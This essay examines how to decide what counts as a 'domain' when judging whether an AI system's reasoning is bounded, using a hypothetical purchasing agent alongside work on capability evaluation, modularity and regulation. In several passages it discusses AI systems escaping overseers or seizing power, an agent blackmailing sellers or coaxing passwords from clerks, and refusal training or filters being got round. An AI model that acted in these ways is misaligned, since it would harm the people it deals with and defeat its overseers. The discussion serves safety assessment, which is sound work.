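# What Counts as a Domain When Judging Whether an AI's Reasoning Is Bounded

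## What it means to say that an AI reasons well in only one domain

An AI system has bounded competence when it reasons well about problems inside a stated domain and poorly about those outside it. Chess programs and route planners are familiar examples. The description is harder to apply to the systems behind today's chatbots, which the same person may use in one morning to correct a contract and plan a holiday. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a domain.

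A domain is a subject matter, or a class of problems, that a system reasons about. Arbital's *Cognitive domain*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them), illustrates the idea with a robotic car. The car's domain is driving legally and safely in a city. The component that plots its route may have a different domain, which is finding paths with low total weight through a network whose links are each assigned a weight. That description isn't specific to streets, and the same component could also route parcels or telephone calls. One machine can therefore have several domains at once, depending on which part one considers and how abstractly one describes its work.

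A domain is what a system reasons about. A shared operation is a reasoning step used in many domains, such as predicting what another person or program will do. Means-end reasoning is another shared operation. It consists of choosing actions by working out which of them would bring about a given end. A traveller who has to be in Lyon by noon and works back from there to the 8:04 train reasons this way, and so does a program that searches for a winning sequence of moves. Someone who says that an AI is good "only at chemistry" has not yet said whether its planning in chemistry would work on anything else.

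### A Go program and a purchasing agent

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, is a very clear case of bounded competence. Its input is the arrangement of stones on a 19-by-19 board, together with a few recent positions, and its output is a choice among 361 points and a pass. A neural network (a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, store what it has learned) suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, while a search procedure follows the suggestions many turns ahead. This is superhuman means-end reasoning, and it includes predicting an opponent.

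The same program cannot reason about blackmail, because no pattern of stones represents a secret, a victim who fears its release, or a demand. In the online discussion *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, one participant gives two reasons why chess programs are safe, and both apply to Go. The rules make it easy to specify which moves the program may consider, and modeling anything beyond the board would not help it play better.

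A manufacturer might use a language-model agent to do its buying. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It becomes an agent when software lets it act on what it writes, in this case by searching catalogues, emailing sellers and placing orders up to a spending limit. If the manufacturer needs 400 pairs of cut-resistant gloves before its stock runs out in three weeks, the agent has to work back from that date to the last day it can safely order. It also has to collect quotes, decide which to mention to the other sellers, and guess whether a seller who calls an offer final means it.

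Blackmail has little in common with playing Go, but it requires reasoning similar to what a good purchasing agent does every day. To bargain, the agent works out what a seller wants to avoid (losing the order), states a condition and makes the consequence believable. Blackmailing someone with an embarrassing photograph involves much the same steps. The agent may still be unable to blackmail anyone, or may refuse to, but the label "purchasing" is no reason to think so.

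### Why people want to know

The question matters most to people who worry that a very capable AI could take power from the humans who run it.

Some people hope for systems that do excellent science or engineering but cannot reason about seizing power at all. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one such plan, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools for reading its internal workings to check that its reasoning covers nothing else. A system with no model of human beings would be far less able to trick them, and its answers on a problem like protein folding could still be very valuable. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who leads a team at Microsoft AI, expects domain-specific superintelligences to pose "less severe alignment or containment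 challenges". The Go program lends this hope some support. A participant in *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* points out that training on a game alone rewards only play, so any capacity the network spent on the outside world would make it play worse, and training would tend to remove it. The participant thinks the same could be true of much of science, as long as the trainers score results on scientific merit and ignore what happens once somebody uses them.

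Others doubt that an AI's reasoning can stay within one domain once the work gets hard. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, the 2024 report that prompted the discussion, starts from projects on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can write out the steps of such a project beforehand, so people can only describe the result they want. The system then meets obstacles it was not trained for and has to devise strategies and learn new skills as it goes. Many of those skills, such as predicting a complex system from limited and indirect evidence, would be equally useful for escaping its overseers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* also acknowledges weaknesses in STEM AI. A model that considers only its permitted subjects might create other models that consider more, and a model that knows nothing about people could not help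 with alignment research. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence, is concerned with systems that could run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms, for which it sees a vast market. It does not object to single-minded means-end search in chess or chip design.

The two camps are closer than their conclusions suggest. The doubters grant that a safe science system is possible in principle, and both sides accept formal theorem-proving as a task whose solutions one can define without mentioning the future of the world. They disagree about tasks such as designing a fusion rocket. The hopeful participant thinks a system could work from general principles, or inside a simulation, without ever considering its answer's effects in reality. The doubters reply that a good rocket design must work when people build it, so the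 system has to reason about how a given metal will behave after a factory shapes it. For cancer, the only way designers know to define success is a living, healthy patient.

Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* describes an underlying disagreement about general intelligence. People who credit human success in so many fields to one general ability expect a superb car designer to be close to a superb mathematician. People more struck by the fact that AlphaGo cannot drive a car expect specialised designs to be natural, and perhaps more efficient. People also dispute whether hard problems in different fields require the same deep patterns of reasoning. An assessor can't learn much about a particular system from either view, as Suleyman's leading example shows. It is a medical program that solved 85% of a journal's difficult diagnostic cases, where doctors solve about 20%. The program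 is an orchestrator, meaning that it directs other models, and its narrow job is not evidence that those models are narrow.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and use them to answer questions, but would have no goals of its own. Such a system might understand very well how someone could seize power. Its safety would depend on having no motive to do so, and we would neither need nor expect to find that its competence was bounded.

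### How training gives a system its abilities

The Go program and the purchasing agent came by their abilities in different ways, and several tests of a boundary depend on the difference.

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of human writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights to make the correct fragment more likely. The collection includes chemistry, contracts, crime novels and divorce proceedings, and the network learns something from all of them.

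Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for a purpose, such as several thousand successful purchase negotiations. It starts from the pretrained weights, so it can improve one skill without erasing the others.

In reinforcement learning, the system tries things, a person or a program scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Nobody has to demonstrate the right steps, so the system can find methods its trainers never thought of. AlphaGo Zero learned only this way, by playing against itself, while developers of language models usually apply reinforcement learning after pretraining.

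AlphaGo Zero was trained only on Go. The purchasing agent may have spent its last weeks of training on nothing but purchase orders, but it had already learned from a wide range of text, including blackmail plots. People disagree about how much of its ability comes from each stage. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* attributes almost all of a language model's capability to pretraining, in which the network imitates people. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that reinforcement learning now makes up a growing share of training, and that older papers may no longer settle the point. The objection is reasonable, because the answer could change from one generation of models to the next. A system's limits also depend on how it is run after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits significant recent gains to techniques that let a system use more computing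 power on intermediate steps before it answers, so a model that fails a problem when it must reply at once may solve it when it can work through those steps.

### One set of results, three verdicts

Suppose the manufacturer tries its agent on five jobs, with these results:

| Job | Result |
|---|---|
| Buying gloves, packaging and machine parts | Good |
| Selling two used forklifts | Good |
| Agreeing a day rate with a temporary electrician | Good |
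| Planning the layout of a new warehouse | Poor |
| Finding the fault in a broken compressor | Poor |

The purchasing manager and the finance director both have the facts right, but they define the domain differently. The purchasing manager takes it to be buying supplies. The agent also reasons well when it sells forklifts and settles wages, which are outside that domain, so she concludes that its competence is not bounded. The finance director takes the domain to be agreeing a price with another party. The agent scores well on the first three jobs, which fall inside that domain, and poorly on the last two, which fall outside it, so he concludes that its competence is bounded.

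The head of security is thinking of a third domain, getting people to do things by writing to them. Persuading a clerk to reveal a password belongs to that domain as much as persuading a seller to lower a price, but nobody has tested the agent on the password task. She therefore cannot yet judge whether the agent's reasoning is bounded. Hers is the version of the question that the alignment writers care about.

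Planning a warehouse layout and getting gloves delivered on time both take planning, so a poor score on the layout is hard to interpret. The agent may have a way of planning that works only for orders and deadlines, or it may plan well but not know how much room a forklift needs to turn.

There is also something suspicious about how neatly the finance director's domain fits. Anyone can draw a line around a system's successes afterwards and call the inside a domain. If the claim is to predict how the agent will do on a sixth job, the line has to come before the results. An assessor who wants a verdict that other people can check would do the work in this order:

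1. Decide whether the claim is about the system itself or about its deployment, meaning the users, inputs, tools and permissions it has in use.
2. Choose a rule that fixes where the domain ends, and write it down before testing. One candidate is separability, the possibility of learning to reason well about one thing without learning to reason well about another.
3. List the shared operations that the work requires, and state whether each belongs to the domain or to the background, the general knowledge and methods that the assessor takes for granted.
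4. Test on both sides of the line, comparing scores and checking whether training on one side changes performance on the other.
5. Look inside the network, for instance by disabling parts of it and recording which abilities suffer.
6. For each failure outside the line, find out whether the system lacks the ability, lacks some piece of knowledge, or has the ability and runs into a restriction that somebody added.
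7. Write a verdict that names the domain, the rule and the tests, and claims no more than they support.

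## Deciding whether the claim is about the system or its deployment

A vendor who describes the manufacturer's purchasing agent as "limited to purchasing" could mean any of four things.

| What the vendor might mean | Where the limit lies | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only meets purchasing problems | In its surroundings: only sellers write to it | Somebody else writes to it |
| The agent may only take purchasing actions | Usually in its surroundings: its software offers no other actions | An administrator gives it another tool |
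| The agent knows about nothing but purchasing | In the system, and in what its surroundings let it look up | Further training, or a manual attached to the request |
| The agent would fail at other work even if it tried | In the system | A change to the system itself |

A system that could reason very well about anything might still receive a narrow range of inputs, have few permissions and have gaps in its knowledge. Only the last row describes a limit on the reasoning itself.

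Permissions can be hard to assign to either the system or its deployment, because they can be imposed in several ways. If the ordering software has no function for bank transfers, the limit is entirely in the deployment. If the developer has trained the model to refuse requests for bank transfers, the limit is in the model's weights and stays with the model in every deployment. A company can also put a written instruction at the top of every conversation, telling the model to discuss only purchasing. That limit depends on both the deployment, which supplies the instruction, and the model, which tends to follow instructions but may be talked out of this one by a persistent seller.

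What an agent knows also depends on both the system and its deployment. The agent may never have learned how much room a forklift needs to turn, which is a fact about its weights. Whoever chooses which documents it can open determines whether it has to plan a warehouse without that number.

Inability is the hardest of the four to establish. Anyone can inspect an inbox or a list of permissions, but people can only infer inability from failures, which may have other causes. Suppose the agent fails to plan a warehouse in January and succeeds in March. Perhaps the developer trained it further in February, and the claim that it couldn't do the job was true until then. Or perhaps somebody found a better way to ask, in which case the claim was false in January too.

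### When a model can do something

It isn't obvious what "if it tried" means for a language model. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin give the phrase a meaning that an evaluator can test.

Harding and Sharadin start from an imaginary man named Kevin and ask whether he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He has to be right reliably, since one correct answer could be luck. But a wrong answer in a dim room doesn't show that he lacks the ability, because he might do well in better light. This suggests a simple definition, on which Kevin has the ability if there are some conditions in which he reliably gets the answer right. Harding and Sharadin think that people who build and test models use something like this definition, and that it is too loose. Kevin could meet it because he had seen all these vases before and memorised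 which were which, or because he was sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happened to be the battered ones.

Language models succeed in both of these ways. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. When researchers wrote examples on which these shortcuts fail, its scores dropped. GPT-4 had largely memorised a public collection of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers were using to test causal reasoning.

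Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. They hold that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. Background conditions are everything around the model that an evaluator could vary, such as the wording of the prompt. The same set of conditions has to work across the whole range of test questions, so the evaluator can't pick whichever wording happens to work for each one. The questions also have to resemble the task. Kevin's success with vases from the Yuan dynasty is evidence about Ming vases only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough.

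A model tries to do a task, in the sense used here, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. This implies nothing about will or consciousness. A good explanation predicts what would happen if things were different, so the evaluator can check it by changing the input. The answer should change when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters to the task.

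Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. To test whether the model is adding, the evaluator can replace 23 with 24, which should change the answer, and then ask for "the sum of 23 and 34", which should not. Now suppose the prompt first instructs the model to output 57 whatever the user asks. The model again answers 57, but it will still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24, so it wasn't adding. A wrong answer can pass the same test. If a model answers 56, and then 57 when 23 becomes 24, it is probably adding but making a mistake.

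An evaluator should first decide how to test whether the model is trying. The evaluator then writes many questions, runs them under several sets of background conditions, and discards every output that fails that test. The model has the ability if and only if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions.

### What to hold fixed

The result depends on where the model stops and its background conditions begin. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights, which together define a function that takes a list of tokens (the fragments software splits text into) and gives a score to every possible next token. They count everything else as background, including the software that splits the text, the procedure that picks a token from the scores, any hidden instructions, and any filters that screen the output.

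They admit that this is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model, and they would treat very elaborate surrounding software as creating a new model. An assessor of the purchasing agent could reasonably study either the language model alone or the model together with the ordering software it always runs in. The assessor has to state which one the verdict covers, because the two may have different abilities.

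An evaluator who fixes only the model and may vary everything else is testing what Harding and Sharadin call a generic ability. To test a deployment-specific ability, the evaluator also fixes whatever the users cannot change, which for a commercial chatbot is usually everything except their own messages. The test questions should then be ones that will actually come up in the deployment.

A model can have a generic ability that its deployment prevents it from using. Suppose a perfect filter stops every threatening email that the purchasing agent writes. The agent and its filter together cannot blackmail a seller, but the model itself may still have the generic ability to do so, masked by the filter. The head of security needs to know whether it does if somebody might remove the filter, or if the company runs the same model in another product.

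A system with bounded reasoning can also succeed if its deployment stays within those bounds. Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that handled only vases he had memorised, although he couldn't spot an unfamiliar forgery. Similarly, a purchasing agent that has memorised one supplier's price list can do its job until the supplier changes its prices.

### The agent's warehouse plan

The purchasing agent did poorly when the manufacturer asked it to plan the layout of a new warehouse. Before concluding that the agent can't do the task, an assessor can repeat the request with the loading door moved from the north wall to the south wall. The assessor can then put the door back and give the room's measurements in a table instead of in sentences.

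If the agent draws much the same layout wherever the door is, it was probably reproducing a typical warehouse. Its failure is weak evidence about whether it could plan this one, and the assessor should set the result aside and change the prompt. If the layout changes with the door's position and is unaffected by the table, but the aisles are too narrow for a forklift, the agent tried and failed, which is evidence of inability under those conditions.

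The next step is to vary the conditions. Harding and Sharadin point out that showing a model a few finished examples helps get it to try the right task, while asking it to write out its intermediate steps makes its attempts more likely to succeed. The assessor might do both and also attach the forklift's manual, since an agent that succeeds with the manual lacked only information. Separate tests can distinguish missing knowledge from missing ability. The manual is a fair addition because it contains no layout. If the prompt included a finished floor plan, the agent would produce a good answer by copying it, which the assessor could expose by moving the door.

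Comparisons between two agents need the same care, because even identical prompts can be unfair if the wording suits one model and handicaps the other. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best and comparing those results.

### Objections to the account

The definition has trouble with a model that cannot try. Developers often train models on people's preferences between possible answers, partly so that the models will decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this usually leaves a harmful ability intact and makes the model less likely to attempt it. A little further training can undo the effect, and clever prompts get around it. But suppose the method worked perfectly, so that no prompt could make the model try to write hate speech. We would want to say that it had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it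 tried. Similarly, a man might be so frightened of spiders that he cannot bring himself to try to touch one, although his hand would reach it if he did.

One possible repair is to ask whether the model would do the thing by attempting something else that it is likely to attempt. This test fits the purchasing agent fairly well. The agent may never try to blackmail anyone, but it may well try to explain firmly what will happen if a seller refuses, and depending on the facts it has been given, that attempt could amount to blackmail.

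A model that never tries passes under a literal reading of the definition, because it never fails. Harding and Sharadin respond that the number of attempts limits how reliable a verdict can be, and they advise caution when a model tries on a very narrow range of questions. That seems right, but it means that the assessor should report not only a percentage score but also how many outputs the test for trying removed.

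Some tasks have no irrelevant details for an assessor to change. In translation, almost any change to a sentence changes what its translation should be. Negotiation poses nearly the same problem, because rewording a seller's email may make the seller sound keener or more impatient, and a good negotiator would respond differently. A test of behaviour also can't distinguish two abilities that would look the same in all conditions, such as understanding a contract and being extremely good at tracking which words go together. Harding and Sharadin accept both limits and add that choosing the best explanation of an output may require looking inside the model.

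The most serious problem for anyone who claims that competence is bounded is that, by definition, a model has an ability if *some* set of conditions brings success. Finding one such set is enough to show the ability, but showing that the model lacks it would mean ruling out every possible set. Nobody can try them all, so the assessor can only report how hard people looked. Fine-tuning offers a partial way around this. On Harding and Sharadin's view a fine-tuned model is a different model, but if very little training is enough to bring out a skill, the original model probably had it already.

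### What reaches a system and what it is for

If the vendor's claim is about the problems the agent meets, the study of the human mind offers a more useful vocabulary than a theory of ability does. Some cognitive scientists believe that the mind consists largely of modules, each specialised for a job such as recognising faces. Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and relevance*, distinguishes three things people might mean by a module's domain. Its input conditions are the features something must have for the module to process it. Its actual domain is whatever happens to meet those conditions. Its proper domain is the class of things the module has the function of dealing with, which for an evolved module depends on what it is an adaptation to.

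The actual and proper domains seldom match exactly. In *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity*, Sperber and Hirschfeld give the example of a snake detector, which may miss a snake that looks like a piece of wood and respond to a piece of wood that looks like a snake.

In their best example, many insect-eating birds can detect wasps, which are dangerous to eat. Hover flies are harmless and nutritious, but they have evolved black and yellow stripes, so the birds' wasp detector now responds to them too. Hover flies have entered the detector's actual domain without the detector having to change. People have similarly expanded the actual domain of one another's face recognition. In a natural environment, the simple patterns that trigger face recognition come almost entirely from faces. Once people make portraits, caricatures and masks, the same mechanism responds to many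 things that aren't faces. An actual domain can grow like this because it consists of whatever things in the surroundings meet the mechanism's input conditions.

A language model can take any text as input, as long as it isn't too long. The purchasing agent's actual domain is therefore whatever text arrives. If it has received only quotes and invoices so far, that is because of who has its address. A seller could add a paragraph about his divorce, and the agent would process it. A fraudster could use mimicry, as the hover flies did, and send a demand for money that looks like an invoice. No change in AlphaGo Zero's surroundings could widen its actual domain in this way; somebody would have to rebuild the system.

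The agent's proper domain is harder to identify. Pretraining adjusted the network to predict text of every sort, fine-tuning adjusted it to negotiate, and the manufacturer installed it to buy supplies. Any of these could be what the agent is "for", but choosing one doesn't settle how well the agent would do at something else. Reading, for example, is too recent for evolution to have produced a special module for it, as Sperber notes. He quotes the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, according to whom people learn to read by adapting part of the brain that already recognised objects. That part turned out to be good at a second function, although it had to change to perform it, as a network does in fine-tuning.

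Sperber also distinguishes a limit on what a mechanism processes from a limit on what information it can use while processing. The second limit is called encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them, because the visual mechanism cannot use the measurement.

A limit on the inputs a system accepts is easy to confuse with a limit on the information it can consult. In *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, Sperber imagines a device that takes any two beliefs of the form "p" and "if p, then q" and concludes "q". A restricted version does the same, but only for beliefs about numbers. The philosopher Jerry Fodor would call only the restricted version encapsulated. Sperber objects that the two devices differ only in the inputs they accept, since neither consults any stored information. The same distinction applies to the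 purchasing agent. If the manufacturer denies it access to the personnel files, the agent will still accept a question about personnel, though it may answer badly because it cannot see the files.

### Can an ability depend on the surroundings?

Philosophers call a property of a thing intrinsic if an exact copy of the thing would have it wherever the copy was, and extrinsic otherwise. A key's shape is intrinsic, but its power to open the front door looks extrinsic, since a locksmith can remove that power by changing the lock without touching the key. Philosophers disagree about whether abilities are extrinsic in this way. One could argue that the key has kept its real ability, which is to open locks of a certain shape, and that the house no longer has such a lock.

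The distinction between generic and specific abilities lets us keep part of both views. Harding and Sharadin borrow the example of a vase packed securely in thick bubble wrap. We can't break the vase while it's packed, but we still have the general ability to break it. Similarly, a content filter can stop a model from producing a threatening email without removing its general ability to write one.

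Threats are a simple case because the model can write one by itself. Other tasks, such as getting a clerk to reveal a password, depend on how someone else responds. If the company trains its clerks in June to recognise such requests, the agent might be able to do this in May but not in July, even with the same weights. An assessor who describes an ability by its result therefore has to specify the people involved. A finding about "clerks with no security training" would still hold after the June course, and would also apply to a new clerk who missed it.

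A user's abilities are a separate matter. Harding and Sharadin observe that a model might be unable to create malicious software while inexperienced programmers could create it with the model's help. Similarly, a dishonest employee might be able to do things with the purchasing agent's help that the agent could not do alone.

### Two official ways of stating a limit

Engineers and regulators have had to write down limits of this kind, and they have attached them to different things.

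The usual vocabulary for automated driving comes from J3016, which the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014. One of its main terms is the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) follows J3016 in defining this as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, location, time of day and type of road. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle designed for one fixed area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

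One car can have several operational design domains. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), technically equivalent to the April 2021 edition of J3016, attaches a domain to each feature. The same car might have one feature for heavy traffic on freeways and another for a particular city centre. The document also sorts features into six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. The level depends on the roles the design gives to the driver and the machine, regardless of what they actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes the operational design domain at Level 5 as unlimited.

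An operational design domain doesn't specify how a system would perform outside it. The vehicle with the 25 mph limit might drive well at dusk or at 30 mph, but its designers haven't committed to that. Sometimes the limit reflects a lack of evidence. Guidance from the University of York recommends that developers consider restricting the defined conditions further if they cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within them. The vehicle also has to detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, perhaps by handing control back to a human driver.

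A manufacturer could similarly define its purchasing agent's domain as orders under €5,000, from approved suppliers, in English. It would then need a way to detect emails outside those conditions, since the language model will accept any text. The description would be useful to the purchasing manager, but the head of security would learn very little from it about what the model could do elsewhere.

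The European Union's AI Act treats generality as a property of the model. The main part of Article 3(63), quoted in *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed ...". A vendor therefore cannot turn a general-purpose model into a narrow one by selling it only to purchasing departments. The Act calls the finished product a general-purpose AI *system*. Callaghan Innovation's *General-purpose AI* explains that such a system combines a general-purpose model with other components, such as hardware, software and a user interface. The Act's "system" therefore includes some of what an assessor would treat as background conditions.

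The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, are meant to help developers work out whether the rules apply to them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the main indicator is that training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and the model can generate language, or produce images or video from text. An earlier draft set the compute threshold at 10²², as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts looked at eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. The final threshold corresponds to a model with about a billion weights, which is small by present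 standards.

The guidelines make exceptions because a developer can use a great deal of computation on one narrow job. Freshfields gives two examples of models that are too narrow to count even if they pass the threshold: those that only transcribe speech and those that only increase the resolution of images. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mentions weather modelling as another case outside the rules. A transcription model does generate language, but only as a record of what somebody said. That limit is in the model itself, so a new customer or a longer list of permissions would not change it. A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it does enough different tasks well.

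Somebody may also retrain a general model for a single job. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Harding and Sharadin would count even a lightly fine-tuned model as new, because they see only a difference of degree between fine-tuning and training. The rules differ because the Commission has to decide who is responsible for a model, while an evaluator has to know whether earlier results still apply after the model is modified.

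At the start of May 2026, the European Commission's website still offered the July 2025 version of the guidelines. They give limited help with borderline cases because, as DLA Piper notes, they do not define "significant generality". Someone still has to decide whether the purchasing agent is doing three distinct tasks or one when it buys gloves, sells forklifts and agrees an electrician's day rate.

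## Choosing a rule for where one domain ends and another begins

The manufacturer's three managers reached different verdicts because each had a different domain in mind, and none had a reason for preferring it. People use four rules to draw the boundary, defining a domain by its subject matter, by the job a mechanism does, by whether a learner can master it separately, or by the statistical make-up of the data.

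### Subject matter

The most familiar rule sorts domains by what the questions are about. Fodor gave the standard version in his 1983 book on mental modules, where he wrote that domain specificity depends on "the range of questions for which a device provides answers" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, 2009). The narrower the range, the more domain specific the device. Other writers look instead at the range of inputs that turn a device on, which can give a different result. For example, a burglar alarm is narrow by Fodor's measure because it answers only one question, but broad by the second because almost any movement sets it off.

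The rule works best for perception. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, gives language as the classic case, because the systems that handle it seem to have little in common with those that analyse colour or visual form. They also break down separately, as when aphasia impairs language and agnosia impairs recognition. Domains of this kind can be smaller than a whole sense. Fodor's likely candidates include colour perception, shape analysis, sentence parsing, and the recognition of faces and voices.

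Thinking is much harder to divide up. Fodor held that the higher a mental process is, the more it combines information from subjects that look unrelated. A chess player's move depends on what she believes about her opponent's beliefs, and on whether she wants to win or is only fooling around. A purchasing agent deciding whether a seller's deadline is genuine may need to know about shipping, public holidays and how pride affects people. Calling the agent's domain "purchasing" describes the questions it has to answer, but doesn't limit what it must know to answer them.

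The rule must also specify which collections of things make up one domain. *Making sense of domain specificity* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) defines a domain as a set of things seen in a particular way. A mechanism for thinking about animals with hearts therefore has a different domain from one for thinking about animals with kidneys, even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys. Similarly, one email from a glove supplier can belong to purchasing, to persuasion and to English prose. Cows, shoelaces, exoplanets and musical instruments do not form a single domain because minds like ours don't treat them as one kind of thing, whereas tools do form one, even though a hammer is very unlike a ruler.

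Margolis and Laurence accept that other kinds of mind would have other domains, which is a problem for applying the rule to an AI. "Purchasing" is a natural category to people who work in companies with purchasing departments, but a language model may not treat suppliers' emails as different in kind from other attempts at persuasion. Everybody can understand a boundary drawn by this rule, but the rule gives no reason to expect the AI's performance to change there.

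In Margolis and Laurence's view, a mechanism's generality depends on how many domains it treats as distinct kinds of thing, not on how large those domains are. They point out that a mechanism for learning about physical objects is just as domain specific as one for learning about tools, although there are far more physical objects than tools. A mechanism that handles only whole numbers is also domain specific, even though its domain is infinite. A mechanism that lumps number, length and duration together as "amount" has one domain, while one that keeps them apart has three. By this standard, a purchasing agent that can order 9,000 products is no more general than one that can order 90.

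### The job and the form of the input

Evolutionary psychologists tend to begin with what a mechanism is for. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban describe the mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms, each of which accepts only inputs of a certain form. A system that estimates the number of objects accepts only scenes that another system has already divided into objects, and a system for understanding speech accepts only signals derived from sound waves. A mechanism's domain includes any input with the right form, whatever it means, because they think a brain system could select its inputs only by form.

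Eyes and ears are the clearest example. Both are exposed to light and sound, but eyes process only light and ears only sound, and nothing has to sort the signals for them. Barrett and Kurzban make the same point with enzymes, which encounter many kinds of molecule but act only on those that fit. An assessor can apply this rule without asking what a mechanism understands. For example, infants seem to have a rough template that draws their attention to face-like patterns, and this template can be specialised for faces without containing much knowledge about them.

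The rule works well for some AI systems. AlphaGo Zero accepts arrangements of stones and a transcription model accepts recorded sound, so an engineer can determine their limits from the input format. The rule works badly for language models, because contracts, proofs and threats all reach them as sequences of tokens. Judged by the form of its input, the purchasing agent's only domain is text. Its job doesn't narrow that domain much. Barrett and Kurzban infer a mechanism's function from its evolutionary history, and the agent has none.

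Researchers also disagree about whether rules of logic are domain specific. From "if the shipment is late, the line stops" and "the shipment is late", anyone can conclude that the line stops, and the same pattern of inference works on every subject. Barrett and Kurzban still call it domain specific, because it accepts only statements of a particular form. Margolis and Laurence prefer to call it specific in function, because it performs one operation, but general in domain. This difference affects how a verdict should be worded, because in Barrett and Kurzban's vocabulary, a program that could plan anything would still be domain specific if its goals and actions had to arrive in a fixed format.

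Barrett and Kurzban conclude that no natural line separates domain-specific mechanisms from domain-general ones. They would rather ask what inputs a mechanism accepts and what it does with them. Beaulac (2014), in *Back to the Fodor-modules*, objects that on this view, calling something a module tells us very little. He compares it to calling a substance a non-metal instead of identifying it as oxygen.

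Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think Fodor and evolutionary psychologists have been talking past each other. In their reading, Fodor describes the mind as something that belongs to a person, who attends to things and makes decisions, whereas evolutionary psychologists describe mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. Both descriptions can be correct, just as one can describe vanilla ice cream by its taste or by the molecule responsible for it. People who discuss AI can easily confuse the two kinds of description. A manager who says that the agent "only understands buying" is talking about the whole system, while an engineer who says that one component "only accepts invoices" is talking about a part. The engineer could be right even if the manager is wrong.

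### Separability

Arbital defines two domains as separate if it is possible to learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing how to reason well about the other. Arithmetic and accountancy are separate because somebody can learn arithmetic without learning accountancy, even if nobody could become an accountant without arithmetic.

Arbital's fuller definition has three parts: a domain X, a set of domains Z that includes X, and a background W of knowledge and general methods that an agent can use on anything in Z. X is a distinct domain if, taking W for granted, an agent can reason well about X using ideas that mostly relate to one another and depend little on ideas from the rest of Z. Suppose Z consists of designing cars, designing aircraft, proving theorems and understanding people, and W includes reading and arithmetic. Car design is then distinct if somebody who can read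 and do arithmetic could learn it without having to learn much about the other three.

Arbital gives blue cars and red cars as an example of domains that are not distinct. Almost every good way of predicting or designing a blue car also works for a red one. For most natural designs, an agent that can reason about blue cars is nearly identical to one that can reason about red cars, and it needs little or no further learning to switch. It would find red cars difficult only if somebody had added something to stop it from reasoning about them.

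Arbital also lists cases on which researchers are likely to disagree:

- Would an AI that is good at designing cars be very close to learning how to design aircraft?
- Would the first general AI with superhuman skill at designing cars, including their software, be at least as good as people at inventing new mathematical proofs?
- Would such a system have to think about most of the facts and ideas needed to understand and manipulate human psychology?

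The question about psychology concerns what an AI that designs cars must already have learned, while the other two concern what it could do next. Such an AI might know nothing about people but be able to learn about them quickly, or it might already have learned a good deal from studying how drivers react in emergencies. An assessor who wants a system that cannot manipulate anybody would need reassuring answers to both kinds of question.

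These questions all assume a straightforward design, with nothing added to limit the system. Even so, Arbital calls judgements about which domains are close "theory-laden", because they depend on what one believes about how minds learn.

### Separability as a ratio

Arbital gives no formula, but one can turn the idea into a number by comparing two costs:

R = C(Y | X, W) ÷ C(Y | W)

C stands for the resources needed to learn to do Y up to a fixed standard. The assessor can measure them in training examples, computing time or money. C(Y | W) is the amount needed by a learner that starts with only the background, W. C(Y | X, W) is the amount needed by a learner that has the background and has already learned X, not counting what it took to learn X. Both amounts must use the same unit and the same standard.

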